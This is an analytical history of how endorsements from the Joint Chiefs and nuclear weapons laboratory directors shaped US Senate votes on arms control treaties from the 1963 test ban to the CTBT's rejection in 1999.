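In August, General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, told a closed session of Senator John Stennis's Preparedness Investigating Subcommittee, part of the Armed Services Committee, that the treaty was "not in the best interests of the United States". Power doubted that the country would keep its nuclear superiority under the treaty, and he believed only that superiority was preventing war. According to Time's *Of Treaties & Togas*, not even McNamara had known that Power would testify.

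Power's earlier views made his opposition less surprising. Time's *The Man Who Differed* reported that in 1959 he had written a book advocating a first strike on the Soviet Union under certain conditions, and that the Defense Department had stopped him from publishing it. It also reported that he had attacked President Eisenhower's defence budget as dangerously small. A senator who knew this would have expected Power to oppose almost any test ban and should have learned little from his testimony.

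The scientists split as well. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, supported the treaty. John Foster, the director of Livermore, opposed it, as did Edward Teller, who had helped to found Livermore and had once run it. But two other former directors of Livermore, Brown and Herbert York, testified in favour, so the division was not simply between the two laboratories.

Their sharpest disagreement was over missile defence. Teller argued that the Soviet Union had learned from its 1961 and 1962 tests how to defend itself, and now wanted to stop the United States from learning the same. In his worst case, the Soviet Union would build a defensive system, leave the treaty, test the system with hundreds of explosions in a week, and "have won the world" if it worked. Brown answered that the hard parts of missile defence were spotting warheads early, telling them from decoys and tracking many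 at once, none of which had much to do with nuclear tests. He said the warheads for a defensive missile could be developed underground. York added that attackers would always have a large advantage over defenders, so the United States should concentrate on getting its own missiles through.

Brown and York had the stronger argument, because Teller's case depended on a nuclear explosion supplying what the system lacked, when its main problems lay elsewhere. Other technical witnesses pointed out that Teller had worked on bombs, not whole weapon systems. But many senators were perplexed to hear scientists contradict each other, FAS reported, and few could have judged the physics.

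On 9 September Stennis's subcommittee published a report, approved by six votes to one, that found "serious—perhaps even formidable" military and technical disadvantages in the treaty. FAS noticed that the report quoted only four people: Power, LeMay, another Air Force general and the Soviet defence minister. The Congressional Record's *Interim Report on Military and Technical Implications of the Partial Test Ban* (1963) shows that Stennis had released Power's testimony in the Senate a few days before the report came out and promised to vote no. Senator Richard Russell, who chaired the full Armed Services Committee, also opposed the treaty, although he and Stennis were both Democrats like Kennedy.

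Supporters played down the dissent. J. William Fulbright, chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, told the Senate on 11 September that every witness but one thought the treaty's advantages outweighed its risks, and dismissed the exception by saying "Dr. Teller is Dr. Teller". He was exaggerating, since FAS listed Foster and Lewis Strauss, a former chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, among the opposing witnesses before his committee.

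### Did the endorsement win votes?

The safeguards were at first only a list of what the chiefs wanted, and senators asked for proof that Kennedy would carry them out. Mike Mansfield and Everett Dirksen, the Senate's Democratic and Republican leaders, discussed this with him in person. In a letter to them dated 10 September, Kennedy gave "unqualified and unequivocal assurances" that covered all four safeguards and other concerns, such as Cuba and East Germany. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* credits these assurances with helping to win Dirksen's support and, through him, the Senate's.

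The timing fits that account fairly well, though Dirksen announced a yes vote shortly before the letter arrived. The New Zealand newspaper Press (1963) quoted him as saying the letter would be "extremely helpful" in calming other senators who feared the ban would favour the Soviet Union. He presumably knew by then what it would contain. The announcement came on the same day as the Stennis report and drew much of the attention away from it.

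Vance Hartke, an Indiana Democrat, shows more clearly how a senator used the safeguards. On the Senate floor, he questioned Fulbright about objections that voters had raised, then cited Kennedy's promises to continue underground tests and stay ready for other kinds, and said he supported the treaty. But the Congressional Record's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963) shows that he also spoke at length about protecting children from radioactive fallout. He may well have voted yes without any safeguards. Henry Jackson and Stuart Symington, two Democrats whom colleagues respected on military matters, gave what FAS called significant but "far from enthusiastic" support. FAS thought that many other senators also supported the treaty reluctantly.

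Some reluctant supporters backed the treaty for reasons that had little to do with the chiefs. One senator complained of feeling "blackjacked" into approving it, because 86 countries had already rushed to sign and rejection would damage America's moral standing.

The endorsement did not persuade every undecided senator, either. Senator Len Jordan, an Idaho Republican, read the testimony, spoke to both Harriman and Teller, and announced that he would vote no. In the Congressional Record's *The Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), Jordan argues against the treaty using only statements by officials, scientists and officers who supported it, because their lists of advantages were short and heavily qualified. The chiefs' careful admission of military disadvantages made them more believable, but it also gave the treaty's opponents statements to quote. Frank Lausche, an Ohio Democrat, also voted no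 on military grounds and told the Senate that it would have been more comfortable to follow the crowd (Congressional Record, 1963).

On 23 September senators voted 76 to 16 against a proposal to delay the treaty until it included on-site inspections, as Voteview's *88th Congress > Senate > Vote 129* shows. The next day they approved the treaty 80 to 19. Democrats voted 55 to 11 in favour and Republicans 25 to 8. With 99 senators voting, the treaty needed 66 votes, so it could have lost 14 supporters and still passed.

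The chiefs' endorsement decided the outcome only if at least 15 of the 80 senators who voted yes would have voted no without it. That is plausible if the chiefs had opposed the treaty. Stennis and Russell would have had the whole military leadership behind them instead of Power and a half-hearted LeMay, and Dirksen would have had much less to offer worried Republicans. It is less plausible if the chiefs had been lukewarm, since the treaty was popular abroad and the Foreign Relations Committee had backed it 16 to 1. The endorsement probably did more to prevent defections than to convert opponents, and Kennedy's written promises gave doubtful senators something definite to cite when they voted yes.

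### What the safeguards cost

The United States carried out about 45 nuclear tests a year from 1964 to 1969, all of them underground. They proved more useful than the chiefs had expected. In 1971 Carl Walske, the Pentagon official responsible for atomic energy, said the tests since 1963 had made effective versions of the Poseidon and Minuteman III missiles possible. So the treaty moved testing underground but did little to slow the development of new weapons. Several witnesses had warned in 1963 that the safeguards might even speed up the arms race.

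The Chiefs' conditions also made a full test ban harder to reach. President Johnson still included a full ban in the American arms control programme for 1964, but the Soviet Union had withdrawn its offer of two or three inspections after signing the limited treaty. Meanwhile, the laboratories and the services had an expanding test programme that they would lose under a full ban.

The commitment to stay ready for atmospheric tests lasted less well. Readiness was expensive, underground tests had made it less necessary, and resuming atmospheric tests would probably have been unpopular. In January 1976 President Ford reduced the commitment from being able to resume tests "promptly" to keeping a "basic capability". In 1993 Congress banned spending on that capability. The same law created the stockpile stewardship programme to preserve the laboratories' skills.

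## What did military support do for the US–Soviet treaties of 1972 to 1992?

The Joint Chiefs backed every major agreement limiting missiles and bombers that American presidents signed with Moscow between 1972 and 1991. Senators approved all of them by huge margins except SALT II, which never reached a vote, so the chiefs' support alone can't explain the results. President Nixon won that support by backing weapons he mostly wanted anyway. President Carter won it too, but the senators he needed were waiting for someone else's opinion. Carter was also negotiating a full ban on nuclear tests, and the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore helped scale it back before there was a treaty to endorse.

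### SALT I and the price of the chiefs' support

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks began in 1969 and produced two agreements in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each country to two sites for shooting down incoming missiles. The Interim Agreement limited new launchers for long-range missiles, on land and at sea, for five years. It left the Soviet Union with more missiles, while the United States kept its lead in technology, especially in missiles that could send several warheads to different targets. The Soviet lead in numbers was much easier to explain to voters than the American lead in technology, so Nixon had good reason to want the military's support.

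Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and the chiefs made a late demand for new weapons. The administration agreed to invest in the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber and to increase other parts of the defence budget. Miller calls this modernisation programme the "fairly explicit condition" of their support.

Nixon gave up little by meeting the chiefs' demand. Kreps and colleagues quote Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, as later saying that the administration was "determined to do" these things anyway. Kissinger had a motive to play down the concession, but the budget supports his account on Trident. Nixon discussed a new submarine programme with aides in October 1971 and requested extra money for it before the agreements were complete. That doesn't show that he would have spent as much on the B-1 without the chiefs' demand.

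The demand may have been aimed at Congress as much as at Nixon. Democrats held 55 Senate seats and had been fighting the administration over military funding because of the Vietnam War. The Pentagon tied new weapons to a popular agreement, which made the weapons harder for those Democrats to cut.

Nixon used the military's support mainly to quiet his own side. Shortly before the Moscow summit, Kissinger met Senators Henry Jackson and John Stennis, both hawkish Democrats, for what he called "a little missionary work". On 20 May Nixon told Alexander Haig, Kissinger's deputy, to approach conservative senators and opinion makers one by one and try to mute their criticism. Nixon said the main point to get across was that the Soviets were not fooling him and that "the military totally supports what we are doing".

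He probably didn't need that message to get the ABM Treaty approved. In January the administration had heard that no more than 20 senators would vote no, far fewer than needed to block a treaty. Haig wrote during the summit that the Republican right would be unhappy but had "nowhere else to go". The Senate approved the treaty 88–2. Nixon submitted the Interim Agreement to both chambers as an executive agreement, and it passed 88–2 in the Senate and 329–7 in the House.

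But the January estimate was presumably based on the assumption that the chiefs would support the agreements. Nobody can say how many senators would have opposed them if the chairman had testified that they were dangerous. Nixon also wanted more than a bare two thirds, since an overwhelming vote would help him look like a statesman. The chiefs' backing may well have helped him get that larger majority.

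Jackson spoke for hawks in both parties. In return for his support, the White House backed his amendment requiring any later treaty to give the two sides equal forces. Kreps and colleagues find it remarkable that he accepted a promise to fix the agreement's faults later. Their argument implies that he probably would not have been so patient with a president he considered a dove.

Approval came easily, but Ericson complained in 1988 that senators had rushed the 1972 hearings and paid little attention to whether the ABM Treaty would allow something like the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's later missile defence programme. United military support probably made it easier for senators to overlook such questions.

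The agreements also did little to slow the build-up of warheads. Miller reports that the number of deployed American warheads doubled between 1971 and 1980, while the Soviet number tripled. The growth came largely from fitting several warheads to each missile, which SALT I allowed. The weapons promised to the chiefs weren't the main cause, because most were still in development.

### Why the chiefs' support was not enough for SALT II

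In 1977 Carter cancelled the B-1, one of the weapons the chiefs had obtained in return for supporting SALT I. His decision showed that a later president can take away a weapon promised for an endorsement. Carter's Secretary of State, Cyrus Vance, called the decision "politically costly" because critics saw it as disarming without getting anything from Moscow. Carter had also spoken in his inaugural address of eliminating all nuclear weapons. By the time he signed SALT II in June 1979, he had a reputation as a dove, and in Kreps and colleagues' account a president with that reputation faces a ratification premium.

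Carter knew early on that he would need the chiefs' support. He wrote in his memoirs, which Miller cites, that he had to keep them satisfied with the American negotiating position because the treaty would be hard to get through the Senate. An anonymous Pentagon official wrote in 1979 that the chiefs had used the treaty as "a tacit lever" to strengthen American defences, and that their support came out of "a silent bargaining process".

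The chiefs' most visible gain was the MX, a large new land-based missile that Carter approved less than two weeks before he signed the treaty. The timing fits the official's account. But Carter had another reason to approve it, because more accurate Soviet warheads were making existing American missiles vulnerable. At the hearings in July, the chiefs called the treaty a modest but useful step and urged the country to modernise its forces as well.

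The chiefs worked for Carter and had bargained largely out of sight, so a doubtful senator could learn little from their endorsement.

Lieutenant General Edward Rowny, who had represented the chiefs on the American negotiating team, made the problem worse by resigning on the eve of the signing summit because he opposed the treaty. He had followed the talks from the inside for years, so his dissent was harder to dismiss than that of a retired general who had only read the text. But he was a protégé of Senator Jackson, who compared the treaty to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich, and the administration had let Rowny keep his post partly to please Jackson. Senators who knew of the connection were therefore less surprised by Rowny's opposition.

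Two days after the November 1978 elections, Madeleine Albright, who handled relations with Congress for the National Security Council, calculated that the Carter administration had to keep all its existing votes for SALT II and win over 20 of the 24 undecided senators. The administration hoped at first for help from Howard Baker, the Republican leader, who had supported Carter's Panama Canal treaties. Carter's aides expected Baker, who wanted to run for president, to demand a "huge and well-publicized price". He came out against the treaty in late June 1979.

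That left Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat on the Armed Services Committee. A White House memo from January 1979 described him as perhaps one of the few senators who could effectively counter Jackson, because colleagues respected his knowledge of arms control and his conservatism. Lawton Chiles, a Florida Democrat, told a reporter that SALT was so complicated "it hurts your head". He said most senators had no time to master it and looked for someone they could trust.

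Unlike the chiefs, Nunn could refuse Carter in public without risking his job. As the hearings began, he said openly that he would support the treaty only if the defence budget rose substantially, and on 2 August he and two colleagues asked Carter for real growth of "at least 4 to 5 percent" a year. Carter had requested 3 per cent. After five years, annual growth of 3 per cent makes a budget about 16 per cent larger, while 5 per cent makes it about 28 per cent larger.

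This was more than the Pentagon had asked for. Nunn evidently did not accept the chiefs' view of what the country needed to be safe under SALT II, and the senators waiting for his decision did not treat the chiefs' endorsement as decisive either. His main concern was the defense budget, but he also had doubts about verification, as did others after the United States lost its monitoring stations in Iran.

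Carter resisted at first. He disliked spending more than the Pentagon wanted, and his staff worried about seeming to buy votes when inflation was high. He also risked losing support on the left, where Senators George McGovern, Mark Hatfield and William Proxmire had already warned him against building up weapons that the treaty did not cover. He partly relented in October, and on 12 December he announced a spending increase of about 4 per cent. Five days later Nunn and 18 other senators wrote to him about America's slipping military position. Kreps and colleagues note that an endorser can always ask for more between signature and the vote, as Nunn did with this letter.

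News of a Soviet brigade in Cuba had delayed the hearings that autumn, and Carter gave up on a vote when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in late December. The political scientist Dan Caldwell, whom Kreps and colleagues cite, believes the Senate would have approved the treaty if it had voted in mid-to-late August.

If Caldwell is right, Nunn's bargaining used up the weeks in which the treaty could have passed. But there is no firm evidence that Nunn would have voted yes in August, before Carter had offered him anything, or that enough undecided senators would have followed him. He did vote in December against releasing a hostile report that Jackson had written for the Armed Services Committee, which suggests he was still open to supporting the treaty.

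### What the laboratory directors told Carter about a test ban

During the SALT II negotiations, American, Soviet and British diplomats were also working on a ban on all nuclear tests. The chiefs disliked the idea and relied heavily on the weapons laboratories for their reasons. According to Defense Department records, they told the Secretary of Defense in July 1977 that the laboratories' work would become critical to keeping a working deterrent if underground testing ended.

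The directors were Harold Agnew at Los Alamos and Roger Batzel at Livermore. Hearings published by the U.S. Senate (1977) list both as witnesses that year on two earlier treaties limiting the size of underground explosions. The White House could expect senators to call them again if Carter submitted a full ban.

The State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee and Presidential Review Committee* describes a White House meeting on 2 May 1978 at which officials discussed a British suggestion that the ban on nuclear testing should last for a fixed period instead of indefinitely. Everyone except the Joint Chiefs of Staff could support this. General David Jones, their acting chairman, said a full ban was not in the American interest because verification might be inadequate and the laboratory directors believed they could not keep enough confidence in the country's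 warheads without testing.

The second reason was weaker than it sounded because, as Jones acknowledged, the directors had assumed an indefinite ban. Those at the meeting agreed to ask the directors about a temporary one.

Harold Brown, who had once run Livermore and had defended the limited ban in 1963, was at the meeting as Secretary of Defense. He now wanted the United States to say in advance that it planned to resume testing when the treaty expired. This would help the laboratories keep their staff and make the treaty easier to sell in Congress. It would also require those who wanted to extend the ban, rather than those who wanted to resume testing, to make their case. The State Department and the arms control agency objected that announcing this could badly weaken the treaty's effect on countries that the United States was trying to dissuade from building nuclear weapons.

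Later that month Carter decided on a five-year ban and ruled out kiloton-level tests. Energy Secretary James Schlesinger still argued on 12 June that, without such tests, the laboratories' ability to retain their skills would depend on whether the ban lasted three years or five, according to the State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting*. Carter's national security adviser, Brzezinski, then set out new terms in *Draft Presidential Directive/NSC*, and Carter wrote "ok" on the draft.

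| Issue | What the Pentagon or Energy Department wanted | What Carter approved |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the ban | Three years, though five was tolerable | Three years |
| When it ended | A declared plan to resume testing | A declared intention to resume, unless safeguards and studies showed it was unnecessary |
| Explosions still allowed | Up to 3–5 kilotons | Less than 100 pounds |

The laboratories' allies got most of what they wanted on the first two points and lost badly on the third. A three-kiloton explosion is about 60,000 times as powerful as a 100-pound one.

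The directors' replies on the three-year ban went to the White House in July. Schlesinger (1978), in *Memorandum From Secretary of Energy Schlesinger to the President’s Assistant*, summarised them in milder language than Jones had used in May. The directors clearly preferred three years to five and expected a limited loss of safety and reliability. A "noticeable risk" would remain because there was a low probability that an important weapon would develop a fault in its primary, the first stage of the explosion, and the laboratories would be unable to test it. The directors were at least as worried about keeping good designers, which would be hard under a ban of any length. The government would therefore have to provide money and visible proof that it meant to test again. The chiefs had asked for much the same in their 1963 safeguards.

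Agnew later claimed a much bigger effect. In *Harold Agnew Speaks Out*, published in Los Alamos Science, he recalled that Schlesinger had arranged for him and Batzel to spend almost two hours with Carter. Agnew said he had "no question" that they "turned Carter around" and stopped him from introducing the treaty, and he cited as evidence the number of enemies they made on the other side.

The records support a more modest claim, that the directors' advice helped to shorten the ban and attach a plan to resume testing. Carter did not abandon the ban. In a handwritten letter he gave the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, shortly before they signed SALT II, he still called for the two countries to conclude a comprehensive test ban. The editors' note to *Memorandum of Conversation* (Krimer, 1979), the American interpreter's record of the 1979 summit, describes the letter.

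The administration also had a tactical reason to hold back. In *Memorandum From Secretary of State Vance*, Vance and Paul Warnke, who ran the arms control agency, warned Carter not to send the test ban to Congress at a time when it might make either it or SALT II harder to ratify. They gave this advice even though they strongly favoured a ban. The National Security Archive quotes them telling Carter in July 1978 that it was "a central element" of efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. When SALT II stalled, the test ban was delayed too, and Carter left office without signing one.

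Still, the directors had changed the argument. *Banning nuclear tests*, Kincade's article on the Carter administration's "cold feet", describes how the debate shifted from whether the United States could detect Soviet tests to whether its own weapons would stay reliable. Supporters of a ban could call on seismologists from many universities to discuss detection, but most of the people with current knowledge of the warheads worked for the two directors.

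Some outsiders challenged them. Norris Bradbury, who had backed the 1963 treaty as head of Los Alamos, wrote to Carter in August 1978 with the physicists Richard Garwin and Carson Mark. They argued that regularly inspecting warheads and replacing ageing parts could keep them reliable without nuclear tests. This was a serious technical disagreement, since Mark had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos for decades. But the letter arrived after Carter had accepted the three-year limit.

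### INF and START I under Republican presidents

Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It eliminated both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told senators that the chiefs unanimously supported it.

The best-known military critic of the INF Treaty was General Bernard Rogers, who had commanded NATO's forces in Europe until the summer of 1987. Rogers thought the treaty would remove the weapons that most clearly allowed NATO to strike Soviet territory from Western Europe, and would leave the alliance more exposed to the larger Soviet army. He had recent experience of those forces, but he had also overseen the arrival of the American missiles that the treaty would scrap, so his opposition probably surprised few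 people.

Conservative senators also had doubts. Ericson reported in January 1988 that some wanted to amend the treaty or attach conditions, while Reagan was urging them to approve it unchanged. One possible condition in Ericson's guide, a statement in favour of building up NATO's conventional forces, would have partly answered Rogers's concern. The Senate approved the treaty on 27 May 1988 by 93 votes to 5.

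Reagan's reputation made Rogers easier to ignore. Reagan had spent years expanding the armed forces and had attacked SALT II as a candidate, so hardly anyone could suspect him of wanting an excuse to disarm. Rowny, who had resigned over SALT II, was now one of his advisers on arms control. Democrats mostly favoured arms control anyway, so most of the 34 votes needed to defeat the treaty would have had to come from Reagan's own party.

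President George H. W. Bush signed START I in July 1991. It reduced long-range nuclear forces, which SALT had only capped. General Colin Powell, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, testified in favour, and the Senate approved it 93 to 6 on 1 October 1992. The party figures below come from Kreps and colleagues.

| Treaty | Vote | Yes votes needed | Yes votes to spare | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour |
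|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | 88–2 | 60 | 28 | 98% | 98% |
| INF Treaty, 1988 | 93–5 | 66 | 27 | 98% | 91% |
| START I, 1992 | 93–6 | 66 | 27 | 98% | 88% |

As with the 1963 test ban, lukewarm support from the chiefs probably wouldn't have changed any of these results, since each treaty had at least 27 votes to spare.

The margins do not prove that a hawkish president was the reason either, because the treaties were also attractive in themselves. INF required the Soviet Union to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States and to admit American inspectors. The Soviet Union no longer existed when the Senate voted on START I, and many senators were more worried about losing track of its weapons than about being outgunned.

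## Why did serving chiefs and laboratory directors fail to save the test ban treaty in 1999?

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty permanently bans all nuclear explosions everywhere. President Clinton signed it in 1996 and sent it to the Senate in September 1997. The Joint Chiefs endorsed it and the three laboratory directors gave it conditional support, but the Senate rejected it by 51 votes to 48 on 13 October 1999. Opponents already had more than enough votes to defeat it before any of these officials testified that month, so the testimony alone can't have caused the defeat, but opponents quoted the directors' careful answers as readily as supporters did.

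### Can warheads stay reliable without explosive tests?

A warhead has thousands of parts, and they age. John Browne, then director of Los Alamos, gave senators two examples in his written testimony, *Maintaining America's Nuclear Deterrent via Stockpile Stewardship* (Browne, 1999). The plastic in high explosives dries out, much as a car's dashboard does, and can leave cracks. The plutonium core would have to last longer than people had been making plutonium, and nobody knew whether old cores would fail gradually, leaving time to replace them, or whether many would fail at once.

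Until 1992 the laboratories could settle such doubts by exploding a warhead. In a letter to the Senate's leaders, six former defence secretaries cited a 1993 presidential report's finding that about a third of the designs fielded since 1958 had needed nuclear tests to resolve problems found after deployment. Opponents added that in three quarters of those cases, only testing had revealed the problem. The stockpile also had only nine types of warhead left, so one serious fault could affect a large share of it.

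These figures show how the laboratories worked when they could test, but they don't show that testing was necessary. Browne said that Los Alamos had since found several problems that it would probably have used a test to resolve in the past, and had resolved them all without one. Stockpile stewardship, the programme that replaced testing, let scientists check each fault against data from more than 1,000 past explosions. The former secretaries replied that without a test nobody could be sure a repair had worked. The two sides disagreed about how much confidence to place in a repair that had passed every check except a nuclear test, which was the most direct one.

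Some opponents wanted more than reliability. General John Vessey, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wanted new weapons. He wrote to the Armed Services Committee that 20 years of stewardship would cost about $100 billion and leave the country with restored weapons of a design at least 30 years old. Even a perfect guarantee of reliability from the laboratories would not have met that objection. However, Paul Robinson, the director of Sandia, pointed out that the country could still adapt designs it had already tested, as it had recently done when it turned an existing bomb into one that penetrates the ground, without a nuclear test.

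### The six safeguards of 1995

Clinton's negotiators first proposed a treaty that allowed very small explosions and let countries leave easily after ten years. Stephen Ledogar, the chief US negotiator, told the Foreign Relations Committee that no country supported the ten-year exit. The administration then moved towards a permanent ban on all explosions, which made the laboratories' cooperation more important and harder to get.

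Robinson (1999), in *Statement of C. Paul Robinson*, describes the bargaining of August 1995 with unusual frankness. White House officials asked the directors, "What would it take to get you on-board?" They then offered one provision after another to meet the directors' concerns. Clinton announced the result on 11 August as conditions for joining a treaty:

- **A:** a stewardship programme to keep confidence in the warheads high
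- **B:** modern laboratories that can attract and keep good scientists
- **C:** a basic ability to resume nuclear testing
- **D:** research into better monitoring of the treaty
- **E:** better intelligence on other countries' nuclear weapons
- **F:** readiness to withdraw from the treaty if a critical warhead needs testing

The first five safeguards largely updated what the chiefs obtained in 1963, but safeguard F was new. It relied on the annual judgements about each type of warhead. If the Secretaries of Defense and Energy told the president that they could no longer certify a type critical to deterrence, the president "would be prepared to withdraw", in consultation with Congress, and carry out whatever tests were needed.

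Robinson called this by far the most important concession, and said the directors got it "somewhat to our dismay." He didn't explain why, but perhaps they had expected a refusal, which would have given them a reason to stay out. The safeguard was also weaker than it looked, because it did not oblige a president to withdraw. Former Secretary of State Henry Kissinger thought a president would be very reluctant to leave a treaty with so many members.

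In Kreps and colleagues' terms, safeguards A and B look like side payments, but the government would have to keep making them for decades after the vote. Robinson thought it was already falling behind on them. None of the officials who had negotiated the safeguards was still in place, and budget officials answered the laboratories' requests with "everyone needs more money". He also recalled that funding for readiness to test had fallen by about half each year after the 1963 treaty took effect. He wanted the Senate to write all six safeguards into its resolution and review them regularly. He also wanted it to add a promise to maintain the factories that make warhead parts, which the directors had failed to ask for in 1995.

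### What the witnesses told senators

The Armed Services Committee held three days of hearings. Its chairman, John Warner, a Virginia Republican who opposed the treaty, summarized the first two days in the Congressional Record (1999) for 6 October. On 5 October, laboratory and CIA experts testified behind closed doors. The next morning, Defense Secretary William Cohen and General Hugh Shelton, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, testified in support of the treaty. General John Shalikashvili, Shelton's predecessor, supported it that afternoon, and James Schlesinger, a former Secretary of Defense and of Energy, opposed it.

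Shelton clearly endorsed the treaty. Carl Levin, the senior Democrat on the committee, quoted him as saying that "the world will be a safer place with the treaty than without it". Levin added that every member of the Joint Chiefs supported it and that Cohen and Shelton had confirmed their personal views under direct questioning. But Warner pointed out that Cohen and Shelton had also acknowledged at that hearing that it could take ten years or more to learn whether the new computer tools could replace testing. Schlesinger said that, at best, the tools would slow the loss of confidence in the warheads.

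The three directors appeared on 7 October. Bruce Tarter of Livermore said stewardship had an "excellent chance" of success but was "not a sure thing". He reported encouraging results, including no sign of catastrophic ageing and a first batch of refurbished missile warheads that February. But the warheads needed more upkeep than expected, and he described "a race against time" to finish the new tools within about a decade, before the scientists who had carried out real tests retired.

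Browne was confident that a "fully supported and sustained" programme could maintain the deterrent. But he said his confidence was falling every year because of trends including budget shortfalls, a growing number of faults to resolve and unfunded extra work. He also said that even a complete set of tools could not confirm everything, because no laboratory can reproduce the pressures and temperatures inside a nuclear explosion.

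Robinson was the most doubtful about the treaty itself. The directors had often said that stewardship was the best way they knew to maintain warheads without testing. Robinson told senators this was "in some sense a tautology", because the government had told them to consider only options without testing. If they had been free to choose, they would have kept some tests.

Robinson objected most to the limit of zero. The United States understood the treaty to forbid any experiment in which a nuclear chain reaction sustains itself, however small the explosion. Robinson said only the experimenter could tell such an experiment from a permitted one. Monitors aimed to detect explosions of about one kiloton, and he believed some smaller tests could be useful to a weapons designer. The United States would be at "an intolerable disadvantage", he said, if it kept strictly to zero while other countries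 tested up to the limit of detection. He would have preferred to let every country test up to that limit. His concern carried more weight because the CIA had difficulty judging recent activity at a Russian test site, and because he had negotiated the inspection rules for two earlier testing treaties with the Soviet Union.

### How both sides quoted the same directors

Levin pressed the directors to say whether they were "on board". The next day, senators argued about how the directors had answered, and the Congressional Record (1999) for 8 October shows the senators reading from different pages of the same transcript.

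Joseph Biden, the senior Democrat on Foreign Relations, read from page 59, where Robinson said he would accept stewardship as a substitute for nuclear tests. Tarter said yes, provided safeguard F was in place, and Browne said yes if the funding was also provided. Warner read from page 50, where he had asked when the new tools would be ready. Browne and Tarter thought between 2005 and 2010, while Robinson guessed 10 to 20 years.

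These answers are consistent. The laboratories were already certifying warheads with the tools they had, and they expected to need better ones as the warheads aged. Biden quoted the directors' decision, and Warner quoted the risk they had accepted in making it. But a senator who heard only Biden's speech would have had a very different idea of where the directors stood from one who heard only Warner's.

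Jeff Sessions, an Alabama Republican, pointed to the headline in that morning's New York Times, which said experts thought a test ban could impair the safety of nuclear arms. He noted that the directors had needed a good deal of pressing before they said they were on board, that they worked for the executive branch, and that the Secretary of Energy had testified at the same hearing. Biden answered with a joint statement from the directors, which the Energy Department had released that day. In it they said there could never be a guarantee, but that they were confident a fully supported programme would maintain the deterrent without testing. The statement was unlikely to impress anyone who shared Sessions's suspicion, because it came from the department a day after the hearing.

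Biden also pointed out that Republicans who doubted that scientists could maintain old warheads were sure that scientists could shoot down incoming missiles, while many Democrats believed the reverse. This pattern would be expected if senators were choosing their experts to fit their votes.

### Rival lists of former officials

Each side also had famous supporters. Most of their names appear in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Final Review of the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2000), the record of a hearing held on the same day as the directors' testimony.

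| Office | For the treaty | Against the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Shelton (serving), Shalikashvili, Powell, Crowe, Jones | Vessey, Moorer |
| Secretary of Defense | Cohen (serving) | Schlesinger, Laird, Rumsfeld, Weinberger, Carlucci, Cheney |
| Director of Central Intelligence | Turner | Woolsey and others |
| Laboratory director | Browne, Tarter and Robinson (serving, with conditions), York | Batzel, Nuckolls, Teller |

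Some of these positions were more informative than others. General David Jones had opposed a full test ban in 1978, so his support in 1999 was a change of position. General Bernard Rogers, who had criticised the INF Treaty, was also on the supporters' list. Edward Teller had opposed test bans since at least 1963, so his opposition was expected. The three former laboratory directors who opposed the treaty had all run Livermore.

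Both sides overstated their endorsements. Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of Foreign Relations, said four former intelligence directors opposed the treaty and counted John Deutch among them. But Deutch had just signed a letter with Kissinger and Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, that asked only for a delay, "without prejudice to eventual action on the Treaty". Kissinger announced his opposition to the treaty on the day of the vote. The supporters' list, dated 20 September, included the three serving laboratory directors without mentioning their conditions. One of them, Robinson, told the Armed Services Committee that any statement implying his absolute support was "incomplete and misleading".

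Opponents did something similar with a page headed "Former Laboratory Directors oppose the CTBT". It quoted Tarter, who was still in office, and Siegfried Hecker, who had run Los Alamos until 1997. Both had been answering questions from Senator Jon Kyl, an Arizona Republican, in September 1997. Hecker had said that one or two tests a year would increase confidence in the new tools, and Tarter had said that some testing would be technically useful. Neither man said in these quotations that the Senate should reject the treaty. Biden read out a 1997 letter to "the Senator from Arizona", probably Kyl, in which Hecker said that Los Alamos had enough confidence in its repairs to certify the warheads without testing.

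A senator with no background in physics could reasonably have given up trying to decide which experts were right. Rod Grams, the Minnesota Republican who put the opponents' page into the record, said that having experts on both sides made the debate "so much harder to understand".

### Did the directors sink the treaty?

Starting in the spring, Kyl and a few colleagues canvassed Republicans, avoiding anyone who might make the effort public. By the end of September, before the directors testified, they had 42 pledges to vote no, eight more than they needed. Many supporters thought the directors' testimony had done serious damage, and opponents used it on the floor the next day, but the timing suggests it was not the main cause of the defeat.

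Forty-two senators had pledged to vote against the treaty, so it could get at most 58 votes, nine short of the 67 needed if everyone voted. To save it, the witnesses would have had to win over nine of those senators, all 13 other Republicans and every Democrat. Even flawless testimony from Browne, Tarter and Robinson would probably not have done that.

Democrats did not know about Kyl's count. They had spent the summer demanding a vote, and on 1 October they accepted an offer from Trent Lott, the Republican leader, to hold one within two weeks. The agreement allowed each party leader one amendment and ruled out the usual conditions and reservations. When senators approved a ban on chemical weapons in 1997, they had attached almost two dozen conditions that satisfied some of its sceptics. Under Lott's terms, a Republican impressed by Robinson's list of improvements could not bargain for them.

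By the time of the hearings, the White House was trying to postpone the vote, and 24 Republicans joined 38 Democrats in a letter asking for the same thing. Helms said the vote could be called off only if Clinton withdrew the treaty in writing and promised not to bring it back during his presidency. Clinton asked for a delay but refused that promise. On 13 October a simple majority could still have kept the treaty off the floor. The Congressional Record (1999) for that day shows that all 55 Republicans voted to go ahead and all 45 Democrats voted against.

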